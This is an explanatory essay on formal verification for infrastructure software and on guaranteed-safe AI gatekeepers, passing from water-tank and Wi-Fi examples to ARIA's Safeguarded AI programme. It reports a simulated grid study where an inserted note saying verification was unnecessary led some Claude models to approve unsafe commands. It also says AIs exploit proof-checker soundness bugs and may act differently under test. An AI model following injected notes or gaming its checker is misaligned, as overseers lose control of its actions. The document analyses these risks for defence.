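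The cheapest proofs so far have mostly been about software that already had a precise description, such as encryption algorithms with published standards or libraries with existing tests. Even good descriptions can contain mistakes, as happened with HACL\*, an encryption library that researchers verified long before AI could do most of the work. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that in nine years of use, HACL\*'s developers have twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Water works software rarely has a description as precise as an encryption standard. Engineers know roughly how the pumps should behave during a storm or a power cut, but much of this may exist only in manuals and in the operators' heads.

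AI can also help write specifications. Kleppmann suggests that models could translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. Trying to write down exactly what a system should do also reveals bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude formalised part of Anthropic's own software and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result, but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't prove the remaining code is correct.

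A model may also differ from the program it describes. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how its engineers found a mistake in the design of a blockchain before anyone had written the code. Their proof at first covered only a mathematical model of the design, so they later had to prove separately that the real C++ function behaved the same way. Projects that start from machine code, like Anthropic's and DeepMind's, avoid this gap, but they need an accurate model of the processor.

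Some software has no suitable formal model. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use and that exists in many incompatible versions. Before anyone can prove something about a COBOL program, they have to define exactly what it means. Old industrial controllers may pose similar problems, especially if the manufacturer has never published how the processor or its programming language works. Working from machine code avoids the need for a model of the language, but still requires one of the processor.

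### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. If the theorem is about machine code, even a new version of the compiler can invalidate the proof, because it may produce different instructions from the same source. If OpenSSL published a new version every month and each needed a fresh proof at $220,000, the proofs would cost about $2.6 million a year. If an AI could repair the old proof each time for a tenth of the price, they would cost $264,000 a year.

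Repairing proofs is probably one of the things AI does best. Sergey used Claude for it, and Anthropic and Theorem's software generates a new theorem whenever the code changes. This could remove one of the main reasons verified software used to change slowly. But if the new proof for an urgent security patch took several days, developers would still have to either release the patch without a proof or leave a known flaw open while the AI worked. Most would sensibly release it and finish the proof later, so their customers would run unverified code for a while.

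Changes to what the program is supposed to do are harder to automate. If the water works adds a second tank, somebody has to decide whether the old rule about high water applies to each tank or to both together. An AI can prove that a program follows either version of the rule, but the choice between them depends on how the pipes connect and which tank the engineers would rather let overflow.

### Who can judge the result

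DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which are the security specifications and the model of the processor. One trusted line for every 250 lines of proof is a great improvement, but the trusted part is still three times as long as the C code in seL4. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one expert would need more than six working weeks to read the trusted lines once. The agents helped by marking about 1% of the codebase for closer human review, but this relies on the AI to identify the parts that need it.

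Much of that reading only has to happen once. Many projects can share a model of a common processor, and engineers can test it against real chips. But each system has its own specification, which needs a reader who understands both the formal language and the system. A formal-methods expert may not notice that a rule about chlorine leaves out what happens when a sensor is being cleaned, and a plant engineer who would notice probably can't read Lean.

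Keles is optimistic about formal verification but isn't much reassured when a company says it has verified its system, because people use the word to mean so many different things. A utility that buys a "verified" gateway has the same problem. The supplier may have proved that the login page never crashes, or that nobody can get past it without a valid password, and could use the same label for either. The utility can't tell which guarantee it has bought unless it has an engineer who can read the theorem, or relies on an independent body that employs one.

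## How can verified software still be attacked?

Every guarantee from formal verification has the same logical form:

if the environment model is accurate and the trusted base works correctly, then the system meets its specification.

A proof establishes this whole sentence, and its last part holds only when the conditions do. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find a mistake in the proof. Verified systems fail in four ways: the specification is wrong or incomplete, the environment model is false, the trusted base contains a flaw, or the attacker takes a path that the proof never covered. (Strictly, the trusted base includes the accuracy of the model. Engineers check a model against the real plant and a compiler by testing it, so it helps to keep the two apart.)

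### How a verified tank overflows

Suppose the tank at the water works is 4 m high, and the water rises by at most 0.2 m a minute. The controller reads the level once a minute and orders the inlet valve to close when a reading reaches 3.5 m. The valve takes up to a minute to close. The proof that the tank never overflows has three steps.

1. At the last reading before the order, the water is below 3.5 m.
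2. The next reading comes a minute later, when the water is below 3.7 m. The controller now orders the valve to close.
3. The valve closes within another minute, so the water stays below 3.9 m.

The proof assumes that the sensor is accurate. If it reads too low by an amount e, the limit becomes

3.5 + e + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 3.9 + e.

An attacker who makes the sensor read 0.2 m low allows the level in the tank to reach 4.1 m, so the tank can overflow. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the sensor's readings are accurate.

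The engineers could allow for an error of 0.2 m by closing the valve at 3.3 m, which brings the limit back to 3.9 m. This would protect against a sensor that drifts with age, but an attacker who controls the reading can choose a larger error or freeze the reading.

A mechanical float valve would have helped. It is a second valve on the inlet pipe, and a float pushes it shut as the water rises. Suppose it starts to close at 3.9 m and is fully shut at 3.95 m. It needs neither the sensor nor the controller, so a false reading doesn't affect it. It also acts as an alarm. Under the proof's assumptions, the water stays below 3.9 m, so if the float valve ever moves, at least one of those assumptions must be false. The float can jam, so somebody has to test it, and the valve doesn't stop an attacker from emptying the tank.

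### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so the service can survive losing one.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. The parts containing the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

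None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on what to store. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in them. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems fits the seL4 and CompCert records, where the bugs were also outside the verified parts.

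Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to cause a bug in ordinary software, but a bug in a verified component also requires a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides that particular programming mistake.

### Wrong or incomplete specifications

IronFleet's developers proved that a group of servers behaves like a single server. Their specification did not require each request to take effect only once, even if the network delivers it twice. The code discarded duplicates anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. At a water works running the altered program, an order for one dose of chlorine could add two if the network delivered it twice.

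The developers replied that they knew about the omission but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of the property didn't include it. That position is reasonable for a researcher, but it offers a customer little reassurance, because two groups of experts had interpreted the same guarantee differently.

Deliberately breaking the code, as DeepMind did with libsignal, is a good way to find such gaps. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet. Their tool needed an average of 18 random attempts to expose the missing requirement in one function and about 8,000 in another. That was a lot of work in 2017, but AI agents can now choose the changes more cleverly and repair the proofs that should still hold.

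A specification can also be wrong. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) reported that the formal specification behind one verified implementation used the wrong rounding constant in a step that decompresses data. Code proved to meet this specification would compute the wrong function.

The implementation belongs to Cryspen, which maintains HACL\*, and the two firms were already in a bitter dispute over earlier bug reports. Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in the library's verified code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in two of the company's libraries, four of them in specifications and proofs. The count comes from one side of the dispute, but anyone can easily check a wrong constant against the published standard.

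### False environment models

In 2017 almost every protected Wi-Fi network relied on a protocol called WPA2. A device joining the network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages (Cryptography Engineering, *Falling through the KRACKs*, 2017). Others had proved the encryption secure, provided that the sender never repeats a nonce, a number meant to be used only once with each key. In WPA2 the nonce is a counter that goes up with every message. By 2017, nobody had found an attack in over a decade, apart from guessing the password (Vanhoef, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, 2017).

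Vanhoef and a colleague, Frank Piessens, then found one that works as follows.

1. The device receives the third message, installs the key, sets its counter to zero, and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker, who is within radio range, blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point assumes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter, so it now repeats nonces that it has already used.

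For each nonce, the key generates a string of random-looking bits, k. The device encrypts a message m by computing m ⊕ k, where ⊕ is an operation on bits that cancels out when applied twice. If two messages use the same nonce, the attacker can combine the encrypted versions:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The key has cancelled out, so an attacker who knows or can guess the first message can work out the second. Network traffic contains many predictable messages, so guessing the first one is rarely difficult.

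Both proofs remained correct. The first showed that the key would stay secret, and it did. The second assumed that nonces never repeat, but the handshake allowed them to. The handshake's model didn't include when a device installs the key, so neither proof ruled out installing it twice. This could also be called an incomplete specification of the handshake. Researchers had written the proofs by hand, but a proof checker wouldn't have caught the problem because it only checks the steps.

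Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, similarly violated assumptions about processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts the outcome of a check and runs ahead, discarding the results if the prediction is wrong. Suppose a program returns entry i of a table only after checking that i is less than 64. An attacker requests valid entries until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then requests entry 1,000. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever secret is stored where entry 1,000 would be. If the next instruction uses that value in a lookup, the processor also loads memory from an address that depends on the secret.

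The processor then discards the result, but the loaded memory stays in the cache, a small store that is faster to read. The attacker can time later reads to work out which part the processor loaded, and so what the secret was.

A proof that the program never returns an entry beyond the table is still true, but it typically models a processor that runs one instruction after another, with no guessing and no cache. If both compartments of the water works gateway run on the same processor, an attacker who controls the web page might therefore learn a password held in the other compartment without breaking the access rules that the engineers proved. Proofs that a program's running time doesn't depend on secrets have a similar gap. The OpenSSL Conference slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* point out that such proofs about source code don't cover leaks introduced by the compiler or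 attacks on the processor's inner workings.

### Flaws in the trusted base

One of IronFleet's bugs made the verification tools approve any program at all. The prover, the component that does the logical reasoning, crashed on startup because its package contained incompatible files. Another tool read the output, found a line reporting no errors, and stopped before the line about the crash. It then built the program as if the proof had succeeded. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving the tools a false statement to make sure they reject it.

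AI-written proofs have the same weakness. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the theorems, so that Claude wouldn't give up early, and then having Claude attack the library for a night with fuzzing tools. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million runs.

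It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that manages memory for every program written in Lean. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. A 156-byte file can give the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number the processor can hold in a single register. Adding 24 gives 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, and the program copies the file's contents into them even if the contents are longer. This is the same error as in the copying routine, but in code that the verified program depends on and the proof does not cover.

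The proof checker can be wrong too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a verification researcher, published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced this to a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used it to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to their postmortem as quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian).

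A second checker protects better against random mistakes than against a deliberate attack. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have the same bug, but Kumar's proof exploited a different bug in nanoda at the same time. Random mistakes would almost never trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but an attacker can look for one in each checker.

Six days before the fix for Kumar's bug, Lean had released a fix for another kernel bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with the access needed to exploit that bug already had easier ways to cheat. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bogus proof that worked because Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions treated a piece of text differently. The kernel was not at fault, and the proof worked only if the user chose to trust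 the compiler. Lean lists that choice among the proof's assumptions, which anyone can inspect.

These bugs weaken one of the main arguments for AI-written proofs, that a model can safely make any number of attempts because the checker rejects every mistake. If the checker is flawed, each attempt is another chance to hit the flaw, and training that rewards only acceptance doesn't favour valid proofs over invalid ones that pass. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this. Brossard quotes him saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

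Kumar meant the Collatz proof as a demonstration, and anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it relied on a trick. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. For a utility, the danger depends on who supplies the proof. A supplier working in good faith is very unlikely to hit, by accident, a bug that makes the checker accept a false proof, but a dishonest supplier, or an AI trying to get its code accepted, might look for one. Once somebody fixes the checker, customers can recheck their old proofs, which takes far less work than writing new ones.

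### Paths the proof never covered

Claude also found a way to crash lean-zip itself. The agents had proved theorems about compression, but none about the code that reads a ZIP file's headers. A tiny file's header could list a size of several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The standard unzip tool compares the listed size with the size of the file before reserving memory.

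Verdi had a more dangerous gap. Its developers proved that the servers would agree on a sequence of commands and carry them out in order. But unverified code encoded each client's request as a line of text, with spaces and line breaks as separators. If a client put a line break inside a value, the server would read two commands instead of one, and the verified code would carry out both. In a gateway with this flaw, a request to store a note about the tank could also contain a command to open the valve.

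Most of the documented failures seem to be in unverified code or to start at its boundary with verified code. Nine of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities were in unverified code, and one of them caused decryption failures in Signal. In its own account of HACL\*, Cryspen reports that users found bugs in the library's unverified connecting code more often than anyone found them in the specifications. The connecting code is 1,800 lines, or roughly 1.3% of the total, and the remaining 135,000 or so lines are C and assembly generated from verified code.

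Other attacks require no flaw in any program. For example, an intruder with an engineer's password can give the tank's controller orders that its specification allows.

### How far the defenders' replies go

Advocates of verification reply that a proof at least forces engineers to write down their assumptions, which they can then test and monitor. Fonseca and colleagues built tests of this kind, which duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs, though this overstates their effectiveness because they were designed after the bugs had been found. But the approach takes little effort, since the tests can skip the verified code and focus on its interfaces with the rest of the system.

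At the water works, the controller could compare the level with a flow meter on the inlet pipe. A sudden false drop of 0.2 m would stand out, but an attacker could instead shift the reading by 0.01 m a minute and reach 0.2 m in twenty minutes, with every reading looking plausible. Adding up the flow over that time might still reveal the difference, unless the attacker has falsified the flow meter too. Operators also can't monitor an assumption that nobody noticed making. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* lists imprecise specifications among the lessons of the Wi-Fi attack, and the model of the handshake left out key installation.

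Engineers can also extend proofs downwards, as the seL4 researchers did, so that less of the system has to be trusted. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, found several kinds of mismatch in a tool that translates Rust programs into a language suited to proof. A proof about the machine code avoids that risk because it doesn't need the translation. Kumar's company uses Candle, a proof checker that has itself been verified. Below the machine code, engineers can verify the design of the processor, but to exclude Spectre they need a much more complicated model that includes guessing and caches. Even then, a factory may have made the chip badly, and somebody can tamper with a sensor. Extending proofs downwards also doesn't fix a wrong specification or an unverified parser.

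The third reply is that each repair can remove a whole class of attacks. The history of Wi-Fi supports this, with some qualifications. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens suggested a defence, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. Neither had been proved secure, and a year later the same two researchers bypassed both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presented the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It included key installation, repeated messages and even a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. The paper proves that a later set of defences keeps the keys secret against every attack the model can express, including many that nobody had tried.

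This took three years from the first attack and fifteen from the first proof, although AI would probably shorten the process now. It worked because the repair came with a new proof, whereas the July fixes to Lean closed particular holes without showing that the kernel has no others. A proof about a standard protects only the devices that follow the new version. If the tank's level sensor reports over Wi-Fi and no longer receives updates, it is as exposed as it was in 2017.

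## Can proof cover the physical world and AI systems themselves?

The proofs described so far mostly cover software and take the pipes, wires and people around it as given. Some researchers want to extend proof to these too. An AI could then help run a power grid, but only by taking actions that came with a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this programme and singles out power, water and communications as particularly important uses.

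They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### One grid command

A guaranteed-safe system has three parts: a world model, which describes the environment and how the AI's actions affect it, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that an action meets the specification if the world model is right.

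Suppose an AI agent helps run a local power network with many solar farms. On sunny days the operator limits how much power the farms can export, because too much would raise the voltage and could damage customers' equipment. The agent asks to let one farm export an extra megawatt (MW).

The specification is that the voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal value everywhere on the network. The environment model contains the network's wiring and the equations for electric circuits. At one point on the network, say, the model puts the present voltage between 1.020 and 1.030, and each extra megawatt raises it by between 0.012 and 0.018. (These ranges are invented.) The verifier takes the worst case:

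1.030 + 1 × 0.018 = 1.048.

This is below 1.05, so the command passes at this point, and the verifier repeats the calculation for every other point. If the agent had asked for 1.5 MW, the worst case would have been 1.057 and the verifier would have rejected the command, even though the true voltage might have reached only 1.038. Wider ranges make the guarantee more robust but also block more useful actions.

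The verifier, often called a gatekeeper, examines only the command, so it doesn't matter how the agent chose it. The agent could be a neural network that nobody understands, or one whose goal is to cause a blackout. The programme's main answer to the problem of AI systems themselves is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI's reasoning if every action has to pass through a verifier and they can prove enough about each action.

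### Grades and uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues grade different versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | 0: none | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
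| Verifier | 0: no guarantee | 5: fuzzing that also looks at the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be zero. The grid command needs roughly level 3 for the model and the specification, and level 9 for the verifier. A high level for one part can't make up for a low level for another. If the model is an unexamined neural network (level 1), even a perfect proof only shows what that network predicts.

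*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why good predictions aren't enough. Learned models pick up which events tend to occur together, but engineers need to know what would happen if they changed something. Suppose operators have only allowed extra solar export on days when the voltage was low. In their records, safe voltages would always follow extra export, so a model trained on those records might predict that exporting more is safe on any day.

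The programme distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is Bayesian when engineers can assign probabilities, as with the failure rate of a common type of valve. Under Knightian uncertainty they have no good basis for a probability, so they specify a set of possibilities, such as the voltage ranges above, and the proof has to hold for all of them. The same method can cover people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model can allow an operator to press any button at any time, much as the seL4 proof allowed the programs running on the kernel to do anything.

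The model itself may also be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the grid agent issues one command a minute, it issues 525,600 a year. The guarantee for the whole year is then only about 59% when ε is one in a million, but 99.95% when ε is one in a billion. So a guarantee over a long period needs an extremely reliable model, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish an ε of one in a billion for a real grid.

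Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. They also suggest guarantees that expire, so that the AI has to, for example, verify a new plan every hour or hand over control.

### Proof down to the hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the bolder claim that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). They distinguish AGI that happens to turn out safe from AGI that people can be extremely confident is safe. If "guarantee" means proof, their claim is almost true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such AI.

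Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scheme in which an untrusted AI has to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. This only works if nobody can bypass the check, so they want proofs about the hardware too. The scheme starts with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors. Each has a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and will reveal any tampering. Engineers then build larger systems out of these parts and base the proofs for those systems on the proofs for the parts.

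A water-level sensor might hold a secret key, use it to sign every reading, and erase it if anyone opened the case. The tank's controller would then ignore any unsigned readings. This would defeat an attacker who rewired the sensor, but not one who lifted it a little way out of the water, because the sensor would still work correctly and sign readings that no longer reflected the tank's water level.

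The same approach could produce AI chips that only work in permitted places, stop after a set time or obey a remote off switch. Omohundro hopes such chips would limit how much computing power a dangerous AI could use and how far it could copy itself. Dalrymple and colleagues list making these chips among the easier tasks, alongside building a machine that nobody can log in to without the right password. The chips seem much harder to secure than the login, because the attacker may own them and have a laboratory and months to study them.

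### ARIA's change of course

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme to put these ideas into practice, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, according to the revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, which Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, published in May 2026.

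ARIA has dropped two parts of its original plan. In November 2025 it cancelled plans to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop AI that could write the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the past year had exceeded expectations, so AI would probably gain the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money into open-source tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second round of funding for applications in which software controls physical equipment, although the first-round projects will run to completion.

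The aim has changed too. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has made society's resilience the main goal, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In its current call for proposals, it asks for software ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and clearly stated assumptions. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central red team attacks each verified system. The programme ends in late 2027.

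For infrastructure, the most relevant idea is a verified firewall. Dalrymple suggested using one to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet. The firewall's proof would cover software and network messages, so it wouldn't need a model of the grid.

The new direction takes the programme away from the physical world, at least for now, so it will produce less evidence that proofs about physical systems work. The change isn't evidence that such proofs fail, because ARIA gave other reasons for it, including faster feedback in information technology.

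### What exists for physical systems

One of ARIA's first-round projects aims to use AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the grid. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* attributes grid operators' reluctance to adopt such methods to a lack of safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results so far: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help to stabilise the grid by quickly adjusting how much power their processors use. Both could be useful, but the list doesn't include a safety proof. Researchers on another project have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do, which suggests how much work comes before any proof.

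Researchers outside the programme have got further on a narrower problem. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites a machine-learning system by Haider and colleagues that decides which lines to connect and how much each generator should produce. Its decisions are certified to satisfy the safety-critical constraints. The certificate applies to a steady-state model, which describes the grid once it has settled, so it doesn't cover disturbances while the switches are moving.

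Ammann hopes to prove more about systems in motion with certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The tank gives a simple example. Suppose a neural network controls the inlet valve, and x is the distance in metres between the water level and its target. The engineers show that, whatever the level, one minute later

new x ≤ 0.8x + 0.1,

where the 0.1 allows for changes in demand. If the water starts within 0.5 m of the target, a minute later it is within 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 m, so it never leaves that range. This is a loop invariant for a physical system. If the water starts further away, x shrinks every minute. A quantity that keeps shrinking as a system returns to safety is called a Lyapunov function.

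For a large grid, nobody could write a suitable function by hand. Ammann proposes that AI should search for one and a small trusted program should check it. The function may be a neural network. The tank's certificate would no longer apply if a water main burst and demand changed by more than the model allows.

ARIA also wants a common language for such work, because a real plant mixes software, flowing water, random breakdowns and neural networks. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

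### False readings at the gate

A gatekeeper can calculate correctly and still approve a dangerous command. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, demonstrated this on a simulated power network with 26 solar installations. Xia tested 1,654 requests to export more power, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. The gatekeeper calculated each request's effect with standard engineering software rather than a formal proof. With unfalsified data, it approved only 3% of the unsafe requests.

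Xia then let an attacker falsify the readings that the solar installations sent to the operator, and the gatekeeper approved 95% of the unsafe requests. It tested for bad data, but few other instruments measured the same quantities accurately enough to contradict the false readings. An AI agent that relied on the same readings would have agreed with the gatekeeper, so its agreement would not have been evidence that the requests were safe.

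A formal proof of the gatekeeper's calculation would have made little difference, because the calculation was already accurate. Wider safety margins didn't solve the problem either. When the gatekeeper required an extra 1% of headroom, it still approved 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe one.

Independent evidence helped far more. In another version, the gatekeeper read four electricity meters that the attacker couldn't alter, added the predicted voltage rise to each reading, and tried a fraction of the change before allowing the rest. It approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests but also rejected 22% of the safe ones, partly because they were so close to the limit. In a comparison that adjusted for how many safe requests each method rejected, checking the meter readings directly let through 8% of the unsafe requests. Mixing the same readings into the operator's overall estimate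 let through 32%, because the false readings still influenced the estimate.

However, an attacker could adapt by making the solar installations appear to be near full power already, so that the gatekeeper would predict they could add little more. This got 87% of the unsafe requests through. Xia fixed this flaw by basing the prediction on the limits the operator had set instead of on the reported output. The best remaining attack then succeeded 20% of the time.

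Honest mistakes were also hard to catch. If the records listed an installation on the wrong one of the network's three wires, the original gatekeeper approved 42% of the unsafe requests and the improved one approved 12%. The meters' records could contain the same mistake, so they weren't a fully independent check.

Xia also put Claude models in the agent's place. They usually chose to read the meters. Without interference, they never caused a violation when the solar data were false. But when someone inserted a note stating that verification wasn't required, two of the three models approved a few unsafe requests. A gatekeeper that the agent can't bypass removes this weakness, but the gatekeeper can still make errors.

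### Biology, society and a changing world

Power networks are a favourable case, because engineers understand circuits well. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, doubts that proof can extend to the dangers that people fear most from AI. Dickson makes three main objections:

- Proofs need complete symbolic rules, and nobody has these for biology, let alone for society.
- Even with complete rules, engineers would need accurate data about the starting conditions. To prove that a chemical won't harm a particular person, they would have to know a great deal about that person's body.
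- A proof about one place and time may not carry over to another, because equipment wears out, people change their habits and attackers invent new methods.

Omohundro replies to the objection about rules that known physics already covers everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has well-tested models. Other critics answer that engineers can rarely derive those models from basic physics and instead rely on approximations fitted to experiments. For example, nobody could have used particle physics alone to predict all the ways water freezes under pressure. The tested approximations are probably good enough for pipes and circuits, but there is often no approximation of cells or societies reliable enough to support a proof.

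His more important reply is that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't need to verify whatever already exists. For example, if the tank's overflow drain can carry more water than the inlet pipe can deliver, the tank won't overflow, whatever the controller does. The proof doesn't require data about the starting level, and it remains valid until somebody changes the pipes or blocks the drain.

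This reply largely answers Dickson's objections as they apply to equipment people build. Good design reduces the number of rules and measurements a proof needs, and monitoring can detect some of the changes that would invalidate it. The reply is weaker for the human body and the economy, which nobody designed to be provable. It also offers little to a utility that can't afford to replace its plant, and Omohundro expects a difficult transition in which older systems remain vulnerable.

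How much engineers must model also depends on whether they want to prove that a system is protected or that it will never harm anything else. They can prove that a gateway ignores commands without a valid signature. But to prove that an AI agent's internet traffic is harmless, they would need a model of every computer it might reach. An ordinary-looking series of requests could trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's server, and the proof could exclude this only if the model included that flaw.

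Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible, because an AI could be very dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans in the real world. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI can also correct its mistakes along the way, and its own understanding may be in a form nobody can check. Dalrymple and colleagues' stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and theirs at least states them.

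*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. For infrastructure, a broken sensor is a much more likely problem than a change in physics.

### Can verified tools replace AI safety work?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about. Simplifying the arithmetic by ignoring rounding doesn't help, because the proof may not hold for the real model. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in a common format 10¹⁶ + 1 comes out as exactly 10¹⁶.

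A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking the AI model's actions instead of its parameters. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the difficulty to showing that the environment model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why. His approach seems right for an AI that gives open-ended advice. For the grid command, working out what could go wrong leads to much the same list of voltages and limits, and a proof then covers every combination of them.

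His main example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. He estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues attribute a more modest goal to Tegmark and Omohundro, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If engineers list the forbidden genetic sequences, such a proof mostly concerns software that compares sequences, and it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Much of the disagreement about what proof can do arises because people switch between these two specifications, safety for humans and a list of forbidden sequences.

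Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes the use of AI to build verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Conventional programs can't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using systems they can't verify. Developers can't avoid the problem by offering AI only as a tool that answers questions, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking which action to take next and having a robot carry out the answer.

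This is a strong argument against relying on proof alone, but a verified gateway would still stop an unsafe AI from using the attacks that the gateway's proof rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a portfolio of methods and say that narrow successes, such as verified sensors, would be worthwhile even if their most ambitious ideas fail.

### What the impossibility theorems exclude

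Some critics go further and argue that verified AI is mathematically impossible. The theorems they rely on are correct, but they rule out less than the critics claim.

The argument goes back to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose a verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe program. Someone writes a strange controller for the tank, called D, that works as follows.

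1. D searches through every possible proof for one that the verifier would accept as showing that D never opens the inlet valve above the high mark.
2. If D finds such a proof, it opens the valve above the high mark.

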